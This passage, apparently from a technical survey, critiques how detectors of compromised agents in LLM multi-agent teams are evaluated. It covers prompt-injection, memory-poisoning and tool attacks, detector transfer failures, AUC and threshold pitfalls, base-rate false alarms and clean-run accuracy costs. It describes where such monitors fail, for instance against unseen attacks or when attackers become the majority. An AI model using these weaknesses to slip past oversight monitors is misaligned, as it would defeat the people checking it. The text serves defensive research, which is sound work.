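Training on labels from the attack used in the test raises the AUC by about 20 points over no training, while training on labels from a different attack lowers it by about 10. Training on the wrong attack seems to make G-Safeguard miss even general anomalies that a simple similarity score detects.

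A larger change between training and test data can reduce a detector to chance. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one benchmark, AgentDrift, had an AUC between 47% and 52% on another, AgentDojo. Detectors using the same kinds of text representation reached 74% to nearly 100% when trained on AgentDojo itself. At the threshold set in training, one detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless runs and 22.5% of the compromised ones. These are single-agent benchmarks with different tasks and tools, so the result does not isolate the effect of a new attack, but it does show that good performance on one benchmark is little evidence of good performance on another.

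### Moving to another backbone model

G-Safeguard was trained on GPT-4o-mini conversations, but it also worked well against prompt injection with the other four backbone models. On CSQA and MMLU, it reduced the share of misbehaving agents for all five models in all four graphs. The largest effect was on CSQA in the DeepSeek-V3 team with a star graph, where the share after three rounds was 74% without the defense and 29% with it.

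The defense had more mixed results against memory attacks. In the chain graph, it cut the share from 41% to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 51% to 39% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Under tool attacks on teams running Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it. In the chain graph, 29.16% of agents misbehaved after three rounds with the defense, compared with 20.83% without it. The share was also 3 to 8 percentage points higher with the defense in the tree, star and random graphs. On GPT-4o-mini, the model that supplied the training data, G-Safeguard lowered the share under the same attack from between 26% and 48% to about 3% or 4%.

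In the Claude chain, the share started at 5.83% both with and without the defense. Without the defense, it rose to 20.83% in the first round of discussion and stayed there. With the defense, it rose to 23.33%, then 26.67%, then 29.16%. The detector may have been cutting off honest agents, whose messages had been holding the attack back, while leaving compromised agents connected. Wang and colleagues don't report detection results for this setting, so this is only a guess. Chance could explain the difference in any one graph, but it is a less convincing explanation when all four differ in the same direction.

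The DeepSeek-V3 results for tool attacks are less clear. The defense cut the share by roughly half or more in the star and random graphs, but in the tree it rose from 47% to 51%. For the chain, the main table gives 42.67% both with and without the defense, while the detailed table gives 50.88% with it. A tester who plans to use G-Safeguard on a new model should at least rerun the tool attacks.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents AcMAS, a detector that uses activations, the internal numbers a model computes while it writes. AcMAS averages activations from attack-free runs into a prototype of normal behavior and flags agents that differ too much from it. Each backbone model needs its own prototype, because activations from different models aren't comparable. Making one seems to take a modest number of recorded runs, since detection improved sharply between 5 and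 20 runs and leveled off at around 50.

### What "unsupervised" still assumes

**The number of attackers.** BlindGuard's main tests use a flag budget of three because exactly three agents are compromised in every test. Miao and colleagues use a budget instead of a threshold because some of the methods they compare give every agent a high score, so a threshold would cut off nearly the whole team. The budget makes the comparison between methods more even, but matching it to the number of attackers gives BlindGuard a fact about the attack that its defender would not have.

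The budget affects which agents the defense prunes, and therefore the attack success rate, but not the AUC. With three attackers and three flags, the defense flags one honest agent for each attacker it misses. If only one agent is compromised, the defense must flag at least two honest ones.

Miao and colleagues also tried a budget of two. They don't name the questions used, but the undefended results exactly match those for prompt injection on MMLU, so the two experiments are probably comparable. Lowering the budget from three to two raised the share of misbehaving agents under BlindGuard from 19% to 27% in the chain, from 20% to 27% in the star, from 27% to 34% in the random graph and from 21% to 23% in the tree. Without a defense, the shares were 32% to 41%. A good part of the measured protection therefore depends on knowing the right number, at least in three of the graphs.

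A version of BlindGuard without a budget uses a score threshold of 0.5 to flag agents. Miao and colleagues tested it on CSQA with two attacks and four graphs. In five of the eight combinations, the attack success rate was within about one percentage point of the rate with a budget of three.

| Attack and graph | No defense | Threshold | Budget of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, star | 50.33% | 27.00% | 22.00% |
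| Memory poisoning, random | 24.00% | 15.00% | 8.67% |
| Memory poisoning, star | 27.00% | 15.67% | 9.33% |

This is decent evidence that BlindGuard can work without being given the number of attackers, though with less protection in some graphs. But the experiment reports only attack success, so it is unclear how many honest agents the threshold flagged.

It's also unclear what a score of 0.5 means. Under BlindGuard's formula, three compromised agents with identical representations in a team of eight could score at most 0.25, even if theirs were the exact opposite of everyone else's. The threshold presumably applies to a rescaled score. If scores are rescaled within each run so that the most unusual agent always gets the top score, the threshold will flag someone in every team, even teams that weren't attacked.

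**The noise strength.** Miao and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on the random graph and measured AUC against real attacks.

| Noise strength $\alpha$ | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 52.4% | 72.9% | 73.8% | 75.1% | 62.7% |
| Memory poisoning, PoisonRAG | 61.3% | 75.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 68.9% |

The detector fails at the extremes because the distorted embedding is almost identical to the original at $\alpha = 0.03$, which leaves the network nothing to learn from, and is nearly pure noise at $\alpha = 10$. It is fairly robust in between. The best value tested for both attacks is 0.8, which is also the value used in all the other experiments. If the researchers chose it by looking at these results, they tuned an unsupervised detector on test attacks. The gain over $\alpha = 0.3$ would be small for prompt injection, about two points, but about seven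 points for PoisonRAG. A defender with only attack-free runs would have no direct way to find the best value.

Xu and colleagues are more explicit about this kind of tuning. They build AcMAS's prototype from attack-free runs, but choose the detection threshold on validation data to balance false positives against missed attacks, which requires examples of attacks. Performance holds up for thresholds from 0.10 to 0.14, so a rough choice may be good enough. The setting for how strongly AcMAS corrects a flagged agent also depends on attack data, because it comes from the 95th percentile of the differences measured in malicious agents.

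**An honest majority.** A score based on similarity to the rest of the team treats the majority view as normal. Suppose, to simplify, that two agents have a similarity of 1 if they argue for the same answer and 0 otherwise. With three agents for C and five for B, a C supporter has an average similarity to the team of 3/8 and a B supporter 5/8, so the C supporters look suspicious. In the undefended debate, five agents argue for C after round 2, which reverses the averages. A flag budget of three would then cut off agents 1, 2 and 3, the only ones who still have the right answer.

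Real messages also differ in style, and BlindGuard acts from the start of the discussion, when honest agents are usually still in the majority. That is a reason to test it with more than three attackers and with a late start. AcMAS depends less on the current majority because it compares each agent with a stored prototype. Xu and colleagues report that detection is good with up to half the agents compromised and declines beyond that.

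**Representative attack-free runs.** BlindGuard uses one model for both kinds of attack on the same questions, so the type of attack doesn't have to be specified in advance. It does need attack-free conversations about a similar task. Liu's results show that a detector can accept one kind of harmless text but often flag another. ProtectAI v2, a commercial vendor's detector, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. A team's own logs are a better source of attack-free examples, provided that no attacker was active when the team produced them.

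### Comparison with untrained embeddings

The similarity score on untrained embeddings uses no training runs and no information about the graph, so it is a baseline for measuring how much BlindGuard's training adds. The BlindGuard figures in this comparison differ slightly from the main results above.

| Graph | Prompt injection: untrained | Prompt injection: BlindGuard | Memory poisoning: untrained | Memory poisoning: BlindGuard |
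|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 67.56% | 80.00% | 72.89% | 73.78% |
| Random | 77.78% | 75.11% | 74.67% | 75.56% |
| Star | 66.22% | 85.78% | 71.56% | 76.44% |
| Tree | 67.56% | 74.67% | 71.44% | 72.89% |

For prompt injection in the random graph, the untrained version's AUC is nearly three points higher than BlindGuard's, although Miao and colleagues describe the untrained version as consistently worse. On memory attacks, training adds only about one to five points, and a difference of one point could easily be chance. In the other three prompt-injection settings, training adds 7 to 20 points, so the network clearly helps there.

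BlindGuard lowered the attack success rate more than the baseline in seven of the eight settings, including the random graph where its AUC was lower. Most of its ability to detect the memory attack seems to come from the general-purpose text encoder and the assumption that attackers differ from the group. Without the baseline, a reader would probably credit all of that ability to the three-level encoding and contrastive training.

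### When labels are worth having

Training a detector on labeled attacks can still be worthwhile. Real compromised agents are hard to find and label, as Miao and colleagues say, but a defender can run known attacks on a copy of the team and collect as many labeled messages as the budget allows. Wang and colleagues produced their training data this way. If attackers reuse published prompts, a detector with an AUC near 100% on those prompts is much more useful than one at 80%.

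Labels can also help a detector catch new attacks that resemble the labeled ones. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tests a supervised detector for agents connected to workplace services such as Slack and Salesforce. When trained on any two of three attack types, the detector caught 82% to 89% of attacks of the third type. It also caught 99.2% of attacks arriving through four services absent from its training data, and it flagged no harmless text in that test. The paper attributes this to surface features that the attack types share.

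Shared features among the attacks probably explain much of the difference between this result and G-Safeguard's drop to 60–64%. All the *AgentRedBench* attacks insert a malicious instruction into data that one agent reads. In the CSQA experiments, one group of agents follows a hostile instruction and the other argues from false documents, so the messages have less in common. *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection* (2026) falls in the middle. Its detectors of conversational patterns reached an AUC of 78% on social engineering and 69% on prompt injection when the training data included no attacks from the family being tested.

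Liu's best detector, Horizon-Labs, was also trained on labeled examples. Its training inputs resembled an agent's data and had no detectable overlap with the test benchmarks. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in a second agent benchmark, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. A defender with the resources might run a supervised detector for known attacks alongside an unsupervised one for the rest, and measure the false positive rate of the two combined.

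### A procedure for testing

The following procedure separates what a detector can do from what the tester has told it.

1. **List everything that influenced the detector.** The list should include training runs, attack prompts, settings and any earlier results that affected a choice. If the training data is public, the tester can search it for the test attacks, as Liu did by looking for the opening characters of each attack. This finds only exact copies, so a clean result does not rule out paraphrases.

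2. **Hold out wordings, families and backbone models separately.** In the eight-agent example, a tester could train on one prompt that makes agents argue for C and test on several independently written ones. The next test would train on prompt injection and use memory poisoning on the same questions. A third would keep the attack fixed and change the backbone model. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) follows this logic for single agents, testing unknown attack categories apart from known categories carried out under a different agent. If everything changes at once, a low score is informative about deployment but not about the cause. One such combined test is still worth running at the end.

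3. **Vary the number of attackers, including zero.** For a team of eight, zero to four is a reasonable range, with five as a test of the honest-majority assumption. The detector should not receive the number. Results should appear separately for each number. Xu and colleagues vary the share of compromised agents from 0% to 40% but mostly report averages, which can hide trouble at either end. Miao and colleagues did run teams with no attackers, though they report only the effect on accuracy.

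4. **Fix the threshold and all other settings beforehand.** An unsupervised detector should get its threshold from attack-free runs that appear in neither training nor the final test. The tester could, for example, decide to accept a false flag in 5% of attack-free runs. A limit of 5% per agent is much looser. If errors were independent, it would produce at least one false flag in about a third of runs with eight agents, since $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$. A supervised detector can use labeled attacks to set its threshold, but not attacks from the held-out family.

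5. **Add the simplest baseline that could work.** For BlindGuard and similar detectors, this is the similarity score on untrained embeddings. For a supervised detector, it is a classifier that sees only how often each word occurs and trains on the same labels. If counting words is enough to reach nearly 100%, the compromised agents are giving themselves away by their vocabulary, and the tester needs more varied attacks before comparing elaborate detectors.

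## What detection rates and attack success rates measure

Papers on these defenses usually report two main results, the detector's AUC and the attack success rate after three rounds of discussion (ASR@3). Miao and colleagues report both, as does *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which presents XG-Guard, a later unsupervised detector. An attack success rate of 27% does not mean that 27% of attacks worked, nor does an AUC of 95% mean that the detector is right 95% of the time.

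### Ordinary mistakes in the attack success rate

Wang and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, so an honest agent that gets a question wrong on its own counts the same as one that an attacker misled. The count probably excludes the compromised agents. In the tool-attack tests on GPT-4o with a tree graph, the rate before any discussion was 0.00%, which is hard to explain if the count included agents ordered to pass on hidden instructions.

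The results for GPT-4o-mini on CSQA in a chain show how much ordinary mistakes matter.

| | First answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 29.06% | 38.12% | 44.06% | 45.93% | 16.87 points |
| G-Safeguard | 26.88% | 27.50% | 29.06% | 27.50% | 0.62 points |

Agents give their first answers before reading anyone else's, so the starting rates reflect ordinary mistakes. With G-Safeguard, the rate barely rose during the discussion, so most of the final 27.50% reflects those mistakes rather than the attack. G-Safeguard cut the final rate by 40% and the rise during discussion by 96%. If the total was 320 answers, which fits the percentages, discussion added 54 wrong answers without the defense and two with it.

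Subtracting the first answers is only a rough correction, because discussion also changes how often honest agents are wrong. On GSM8K, with GPT-4o in an undefended chain, the rate fell from 14.16% to 10.83% while the team was under attack. The attack presumably didn't help. More likely, the agents corrected one another's arithmetic faster than the attacker could mislead them. A better baseline is the same team on the same questions, with the same number of rounds and no attacker:

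$$\text{excess}_t = \text{error}_t(\text{attack}) - \text{error}_t(\text{no attack}),$$

where $\text{error}_t$ is the share of honest agents that are wrong after round $t$. If the GSM8K team would have improved to 8% without an attacker, the attack added 2.83 points even though the rate went down.

The final rate can also make a defense look better than it is. Under tool attacks on Llama in a star graph, the final rate was 70.69% without G-Safeguard and 49.14% with it, a difference of 21.55 points. But the undefended runs started at 49.14% and the defended runs at 38.79%. G-Safeguard can't have caused that 10.35-point gap, which is nearly half of the apparent benefit, because the gap existed before the defense was applied.

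The same problem affects the 33-point reduction that Wang and colleagues highlight for chain graphs on MMLU. It comes from DeepSeek-V3, where the undefended runs started 7.78 points higher. The undefended DeepSeek rates for all three rounds are also within 0.01 points of the Llama rates in the same table, so one of the two rows may have been copied by mistake.

A tester can remove these starting gaps by saving the agents' first answers and continuing the discussion from them twice, once with the defense and once without.

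### Counting agents or counting decisions

Zhang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of questions on which the attacker steers the team's final decision to a chosen wrong answer. In the eight-agent example, the attacker wants the team to choose C. If the team chooses D, which is also wrong, the attack fails under this definition. Under the MADBench definition, the attack counts as a success if the team answered correctly without it.

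| A success is | Does an ordinary mistake count? | Does a wrong answer other than the target count? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that behaves maliciously or incorrectly | Yes | Yes |
| A team answer that goes from right without the attack to wrong with it | Sometimes, because answers vary between runs | Yes |
| A group decision for the attacker's target | Only if it happens to match the target | No |

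Two attacks can mislead the same share of agents but cause very different shares of wrong team decisions. Suppose one attack misleads three of eight agents in each of ten runs. The agent rate, the share of agents misled, is 37.5%, and the majority vote is right every time. Another attack misleads six agents in five of the runs and none in the other five. The agent rate is still 37.5%, but the majority vote is wrong in half the runs. A defense that prevents the second pattern helps the team's owner much more, but the agent rate would not show this difference.

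Counting agents is still useful because it shows how far false content spreads, even when the team votes correctly. It also works for teams that never vote. Testers can report both measures with little extra work, since both come from the same transcripts.

Even the target-based definition needs a baseline, because a team sometimes picks the attacker's target answer without being attacked. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues on MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, the undefended team answered 65% of questions correctly with no attack. If the remaining 35% were spread evenly over three wrong options, the team would choose any given one about 12% of the time. The measured attack success rate ranged from 16% in the sparsest random graph to 48% when every agent read every other. Subtracting the baseline, the attack would add about 4 points in the sparse graph and 36 in the full one, a ninefold difference,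 while the measured rates differ threefold. If the attacker chose the most tempting wrong answer as the target, the baseline would be higher than 12%.

All of these rates describe a single attempt per question, so they understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

### What an AUC leaves out

In the eight-agent example, the AUC is 93% whatever threshold the defense uses, but the threshold changes which agents the defense prunes. The compromised agents score 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90, and the only honest agent that scores above 0.30 is agent 5, at 0.60.

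| Threshold | Compromised agents flagged | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.70 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |

A threshold of 0.50 is a poor choice here, although it looks like the natural one. Lowering it to 0.35 catches another attacker without flagging any more honest agents. Raising it to 0.70 stops agent 5, which is honest, from being flagged and still catches every attacker caught at 0.50.

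Two detectors with the same AUC can also differ at low false-positive rates, the range that matters most. One detector might rank 90% of compromised agents above every honest agent and the other 10% below every honest agent. Its AUC is 90%, and it can catch 90% of attackers with no false flags. Another might rank every compromised agent above 90% of the honest agents and below the rest. Its AUC is also 90%, but it catches no attackers until it has flagged a tenth of the honest agents, so only the first detector is usable in a system that is rarely attacked.

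The AUC also depends on whether the tester computes it within each run or over all runs together. Suppose that in one run the honest agents score at most 0.3 and the attacker 0.4, while in a second run every honest agent scores 0.5 and the attacker 0.6. Each run has an AUC of 100%, but a threshold low enough to catch the first attacker also flags every honest agent in the second run. Averaging the two AUCs would hide this problem, which pooling the runs would reveal. Detectors such as BlindGuard, which score agents by comparing them with their current team, are particularly likely to give scores that shift from run to run.

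Some papers report accuracy instead. Wang and colleagues report a "recognition accuracy" for G-Safeguard that is mostly above 75% on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 under memory attack. If accuracy means the share of all agents that the detector classifies correctly, then on a team with three attackers among eight agents, a detector that never flags anyone would score 62.5%, only 12.5 percentage points below 75%.

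### False alarms when attacks are rare

Tests usually put compromised agents in every run. In ordinary use, most runs would presumably have none, and the detector still checks every agent after every round. With eight agents and three rounds, that makes 24 checks. If the false positive rate is 5% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a clean run is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%.$$

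At a false positive rate of 1% per check, the chance of at least one false positive in a run is 21%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a rate of about 0.2% per check.

Errors probably aren't independent. An agent with an unusual style in round 1 will likely have one in round 3 too, and the detector may flag it each time. If an agent's three checks always agreed, the 5% rate would produce a false alarm in only 34% of clean runs. The real figure is likely between 34% and 71%, which is high for a defense that cuts off agents automatically.

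The rarity of attacks also determines how much a flag means. Suppose a team completes 10,000 runs, and ten of them contain three compromised agents each. The detector checks each agent once, catches 95% of the compromised agents and flags 5% of the honest ones. There are 30 compromised agents, of which it flags about 28 or 29. There are 79,970 honest agents, of which it flags about 4,000. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. In general,

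$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of agents that are compromised, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false positive rate.

| Setting, 10,000 runs | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers in every run | 5% | 28,500 | 2,500 | 92% |
| Three attackers in ten runs | 5% | 28.5 | about 4,000 | 0.7% |
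| Three attackers in ten runs | 1% | 28.5 | about 800 | 3.4% |
| Three attackers in ten runs | 0.1% | 28.5 | about 80 | 26% |

The top row is what a typical experiment would show. The second row has the same detector and threshold, and only the frequency of attacks changes. The last two rows are optimistic because they keep the detection rate at 95%, while a stricter threshold usually misses more attackers. One attacked run in a thousand is illustrative, and a team that reads untrusted web pages all day may face a much higher rate.

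A detector can still be useful when only 0.7% of its flags are correct, because an agent it flags is about 19 times as likely to be compromised as one picked at random. That is enough reason to run a slower, more resource-intensive check on the agent, but not to remove it automatically. Whether false flags also reduce the number of correct answers the team gives depends on which agents the defense removes, and must be measured separately.

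### How many runs are behind a percentage

Most of BlindGuard's attack success rates on CSQA are multiples of 1/300, which is consistent with 60 questions and five honest agents per question. The accuracies that Miao and colleagues report without an attack also fit multiples of 1/60. Many of the GSM8K rates and a few of the CSQA rates instead fit multiples of 1/295 or 1/290, as they would if one or two of the 60 runs had failed. This design is inferred from the published percentages, but the different tables all point to it.

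With 300 answers, small differences between methods mean little. For prompt injection on CSQA in a chain, the attack success rate was 23.67% with BlindGuard and 27.33% with TAM, one of the general-purpose methods in the same comparison. That is 71 wrong answers against 82. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2367 \times 0.7633}{300} + \frac{0.2733 \times 0.7267}{300}} \approx 0.036,$$

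so the 95% interval is 3.7 points plus or minus 7.0, or about −3 to +11. The data are compatible with BlindGuard being clearly better, and also with TAM being slightly better.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the five honest agents in a run don't give independent answers. They face the same question, which may be hard for all of them, and they read the same messages. Once one of them accepts the false answer, it becomes another voice for that answer. Statisticians call this clustering. For $n$ answers in groups of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between answers in the same group, the effective sample size is roughly

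$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

| Correlation within a run | Effective number of answers | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | −3 to +11 points |
| 0.25 | 150 | −6 to +14 |
| 0.5 | 100 | −8 to +16 |
| 1 | 60 | −12 to +19 |

Larger effects hold up after this correction. In the same chain, the rate without any defense was 42.33%, which is 18.7 points higher than with BlindGuard. Even if the honest agents in each run always gave the same answer, the 95% interval for this difference would be about 2 to 35 points. The results therefore firmly support the claim that BlindGuard reduces the damage in this setting, but not the claim that it beats TAM. BlindGuard's rate is 2 to 7 points lower than TAM's in all four graphs on CSQA, which is better evidence than any single comparison, but the tests are not independent if the graphs use the same 60 questions.

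Clustering is much worse in large teams. Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on a team of 65 agents and found 50.77% misbehaving after three rounds without the defense and 11.54% with it. Every percentage for that team matches a whole number out of 260, which would be four runs if all 65 agents count, or five if only honest agents count and there were 52 of them. Hundreds of answers may therefore come from only four or five discussions. The 39-point drop is probably still a real effect, but its size is very uncertain.

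Testers can often narrow the interval with a paired comparison, in which they run both methods on the same questions and compute the difference for each question. Let $d_q$ be the share of honest agents that are wrong on question $q$ with TAM, minus the share that are wrong with BlindGuard. The estimate is the average of $d_q$ over the 60 questions, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $d_q$ divided by $\sqrt{60}$. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the interval is about −1 to +9 points. If it is 0.1, the interval is about +1 to +6 points, and BlindGuard's advantage is statistically distinguishable from zero.

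Pairing helps when both methods fail on the same hard questions, because the difficulty then cancels out. It helps much less when results vary between runs for other reasons. BlindGuard's results suggest that this variation can be large. For prompt injection on CSQA in a chain, the attack success rate without a defense is 38.33% in one table and 42.33% in another. For memory poisoning on CSQA in a random graph, the two figures are 31.33% and 24.00%. The setup may have differed between the tables, but if these are repeated runs, chance alone moves the undefended rate by more than the gap between BlindGuard and TAM. Repeating each question several times would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

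### What a test should report

A useful detection result starts from a limit on the share of attack-free runs that have a false flag. To apply a 5% limit, the tester can record the highest suspicion score any agent gets during each attack-free run and set the threshold so that only 5% of these maximum scores exceed it. This accounts for the dependence between checks. The paper can then report the share of compromised agents above the threshold, next to the AUC. The tester should confirm the limit on new attack-free runs. If none of 60 new runs has a false flag, the true rate could still be as high as about 5% of runs. Supporting a 1% limit takes around 300 runs without a false flag.

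Results for every round show whether a defense stops an attack or only slows it down. In the memory-attack tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku in a chain, the share of misbehaving agents with G-Safeguard rose from 13.45% to 14.62%, then 18.72%, then 38.60%. A test that ended after round 2 would have made the defense look fairly successful. Detection can also get worse quickly. Zhang and colleagues report the first round in which the AUC drops below a set level, which was round 3 in a chain and round 1 when every agent read every other.

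For each round, the paper should report the error rate with and without the attack, both with and without the defense. Readers can then calculate how much error the attack adds and check that the runs started from similar error rates. The paper should also report the number of questions, the number of honest agents and how unfinished runs were handled.

Confidence intervals should treat the question as the unit, and the simplest way to compute them is a bootstrap. The tester draws 60 questions at random with replacement from the original 60, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn question keeps all its agents' answers under every method. The tester recomputes the difference between methods, repeats this for several thousand draws, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If the same questions appear in the chain, tree, star and random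 graphs, each question's results from all four should stay together in every draw.

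## Measuring performance without an attack and the cost of the defense

A defense can silence honest agents, delay the answer and use up tokens even when there is no attacker. To measure these effects, the tester has to run the defense on teams made up entirely of honest agents.

A defense can block attacks well but leave the agent very poor at ordinary tasks. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared defenses for single tool-using agents on AgentDojo. IsolateGPT, which keeps applications in separate sandboxes, lowered the attack success rate from 30.66% to zero. But it also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack from 63.54% to 6.25%. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate to 0.85% and task completion without an attack to 43.33%.

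### How much loss is acceptable

Wen and colleagues combine the two results by multiplying attack-free task completion by the share of attacks that fail. On this score PIGuard gets 43.0 and the undefended agent 44.1, so the detector comes out slightly worse than nothing. The product weighs both results the same way whether attacks are common or rare, which is a problem for a team that attackers seldom reach. A defense is worth having, leaving aside its running cost, if

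$$r\,g\,w > (1-r)\,\ell,$$

where $r$ is the share of runs under attack, $g$ is the accuracy gained in those runs, $\ell$ is the accuracy lost in clean runs, and $w$ is how many times worse an attacker's success is than an ordinary wrong answer.

Suppose the defense gains 20 points under attack and one run in a thousand is attacked. If a successful attack is no worse than an ordinary mistake, the defense is worth using only if it loses less than about 0.02 points in clean runs. If a successful attack is 100 times worse, for example because the team would send money to the attacker, the limit rises to about 2 points. Even then, the tester must be able to detect a loss that small.

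### BlindGuard's attack-free test

Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard and G-Safeguard on CSQA teams without attackers. They used GPT-4o-mini and the setups from their prompt-injection and memory-poisoning tests.

| Setup | Defense | Chain | Random | Star | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Prompt injection | BlindGuard | 90.0% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
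| Prompt injection | G-Safeguard | 90.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Memory poisoning | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory poisoning | BlindGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory poisoning | G-Safeguard | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |

The BlindGuard paper concludes that its defense causes no noticeable loss in accuracy when there is no attack. The percentages suggest that each cell covers 60 questions. If so, the only visible loss is one question in the random graph. But 60 questions are too few to rule out a loss that matters. A team that gets 54 of 60 right has a 95% interval of about 80% to 95% for its accuracy. If the defended and undefended runs were separate samples, the interval for the difference between two scores of 90% would be about plus or minus 11 points.

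Using the same questions in both runs helps, but not enough. Even if no question went from right to wrong, the true rate of such changes could be as high as about 5%. The published totals also don't show whether any did, because the score would still be 90% if three questions went from right to wrong and three others went from wrong to right.

The number of questions needed to detect a loss in accuracy depends on how often answers change when the defense is added. Suppose the defense turns 4% of the answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, for a net loss of 2 percentage points. A paired test would need about 1,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss. Some answers would change between any two runs of the same team, so the tester should also run the undefended team twice and count how many change.

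This re-run fills a gap in the evaluation of G-Safeguard. Wang and colleagues aim for their remediation step to keep the repaired team close to the original in utility, safety and cost, but their February 2025 preprint reports neither accuracy without an attack nor cost. The abstract of the ACL 2025 version doesn't mention either measure.

### Why redundant teams hide the damage

With a flag budget of three, the defense always flags and silences three agents, and in a run without an attack all three are honest. Miao and colleagues say their attack-free runs used the same settings as the attack tests, which probably include this budget. If so, the defense cut off three of the eight honest agents on every question, and accuracy hardly changed. That would show that this team can do without three members' messages, but not that the detector avoids flagging honest agents.

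A team like this can spare its pruned agents because all eight agents answer the same question. Pruned agents also apparently keep their votes, since BlindGuard's published procedure takes the final answer from the responses of all agents. Even losing those votes would do little harm. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time, errors are independent, and a coin toss settles ties. A majority vote of eight agents is then right 96.7% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 94.2% of the time. Removing three agents therefore lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, or one or two questions out of 60.

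The undefended results also suggest that communication contributed little in these tests. Accuracy was exactly 90.0% in all four graphs, so either the shape of the graph made no difference or the researchers reused one baseline run. If the shape made no difference, cutting a few links won't change accuracy much either. In the memory setup, the questions were easy enough for a perfect score, and a single agent could probably have answered them alone.

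The loss in clean runs is the product of how often the defense prunes and how much each pruning hurts:

$$\ell = q\,(a_0 - a_1),$$

where $q$ is the share of clean runs in which the defense prunes someone, $a_0$ is the accuracy in those runs without pruning and $a_1$ is the accuracy with it. Redundant teams keep $a_0 - a_1$ small, so even a detector that constantly raises false alarms looks harmless.

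Wrongly removing an agent does much more harm in a team with specialized roles. Suppose a team has a planner, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester, and the job fails if any of them is cut off. A detector that checks each agent once and wrongly flags 5% of them would remove someone in $1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%$ of clean runs. If the team succeeded 80% of the time without the detector, its success rate would fall to about 65%. A flag budget of even one agent would remove someone in every run, so the team would never succeed.

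Detectors' false positives are not random. Miao and colleagues examined a question about the probability that a student will have to hand in his homework. On this question, BlindGuard could flag honest agents that gave only a calculation or added their own assumptions, because their reasoning looked different from the group's, even though one of them may be the only agent with the right answer.

Replacing flagged agents instead of pruning them doesn't necessarily solve this. *INFA-Guard* keeps the graph intact by overwriting a suspected attacker with a copy of the least suspicious agent, including its role, memory and tools. In a debate, the team gets another debater, but in the software team, a wrongly flagged tester could become a second planner, leaving nobody to run the code.

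INFA-Guard reports some results that may reflect this kind of harm. Under prompt injection on GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, 18.0% of agents gave wrong answers without a defense. With AgentXposed, an earlier defense, the share was 35.7% when it removed suspects and 26.7% when it tried to redirect them. Honest agents often correct one another's arithmetic, so losing some of them could plausibly raise the error rate. But only redirecting suspects also raised it, and with a larger Qwen3 model, removing them made almost no difference (10.7% against 11.0%).

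A tester can directly measure the harm of silencing an honest agent by making one agent indispensable, for example by giving one of eight agents a document that contains the answer to a four-option question and giving the others nothing. Suppose the team is right 90% of the time when the others can read that agent's message and 25% of the time when they can't. If the detector silences the agent in 10% of clean runs, accuracy falls by 6.5 points. A detector that flags three agents at random in every run would silence it in three-eighths of runs and lower accuracy by about 24 points. A similarity-based detector could do worse than random, because the informed agent's message is the one least like the rest. A loss of 24 points shows up clearly even with 60 questions.

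### Counting tokens

The compute needed to run a defense depends mainly on whether it uses a language model to read the agents' messages. Suppose eight agents take part in three rounds, counting their first answers as round one. Each agent's prompt is 200 tokens and each message is 300. From round two on, every agent also reads the other seven agents' messages from the previous round.

- Round one uses $8 \times (200 + 300) = 4{,}000$ tokens.
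- Rounds two and three each use $8 \times (200 + 7 \times 300 + 300) = 20{,}800$ tokens.

The total is 45,600 tokens for 24 messages. If the team adds a reviewing model, that model needs 400 tokens of instructions per call and writes a 50-token verdict on each message.

| What the reviewer reads | Extra tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (an embedding detector does the work) | 0 | 0% |
| Each round once, then gives eight verdicts | 9,600 | 21% |
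| Each message once, on its own | 18,000 | 39% |
| The whole round again for every message | 68,400 | 150% |
| The whole conversation so far for every message | 100,800 | 221% |

Reading a round once and judging all eight messages together takes less compute than reading them one by one, and it lets the reviewer compare them. Whether the verdicts are as accurate needs testing, because a message that misleads the reviewer could affect all eight. An oversight agent that follows the entire run, like the one He and colleagues describe, may be near the bottom of the table unless it summarizes what it has read.

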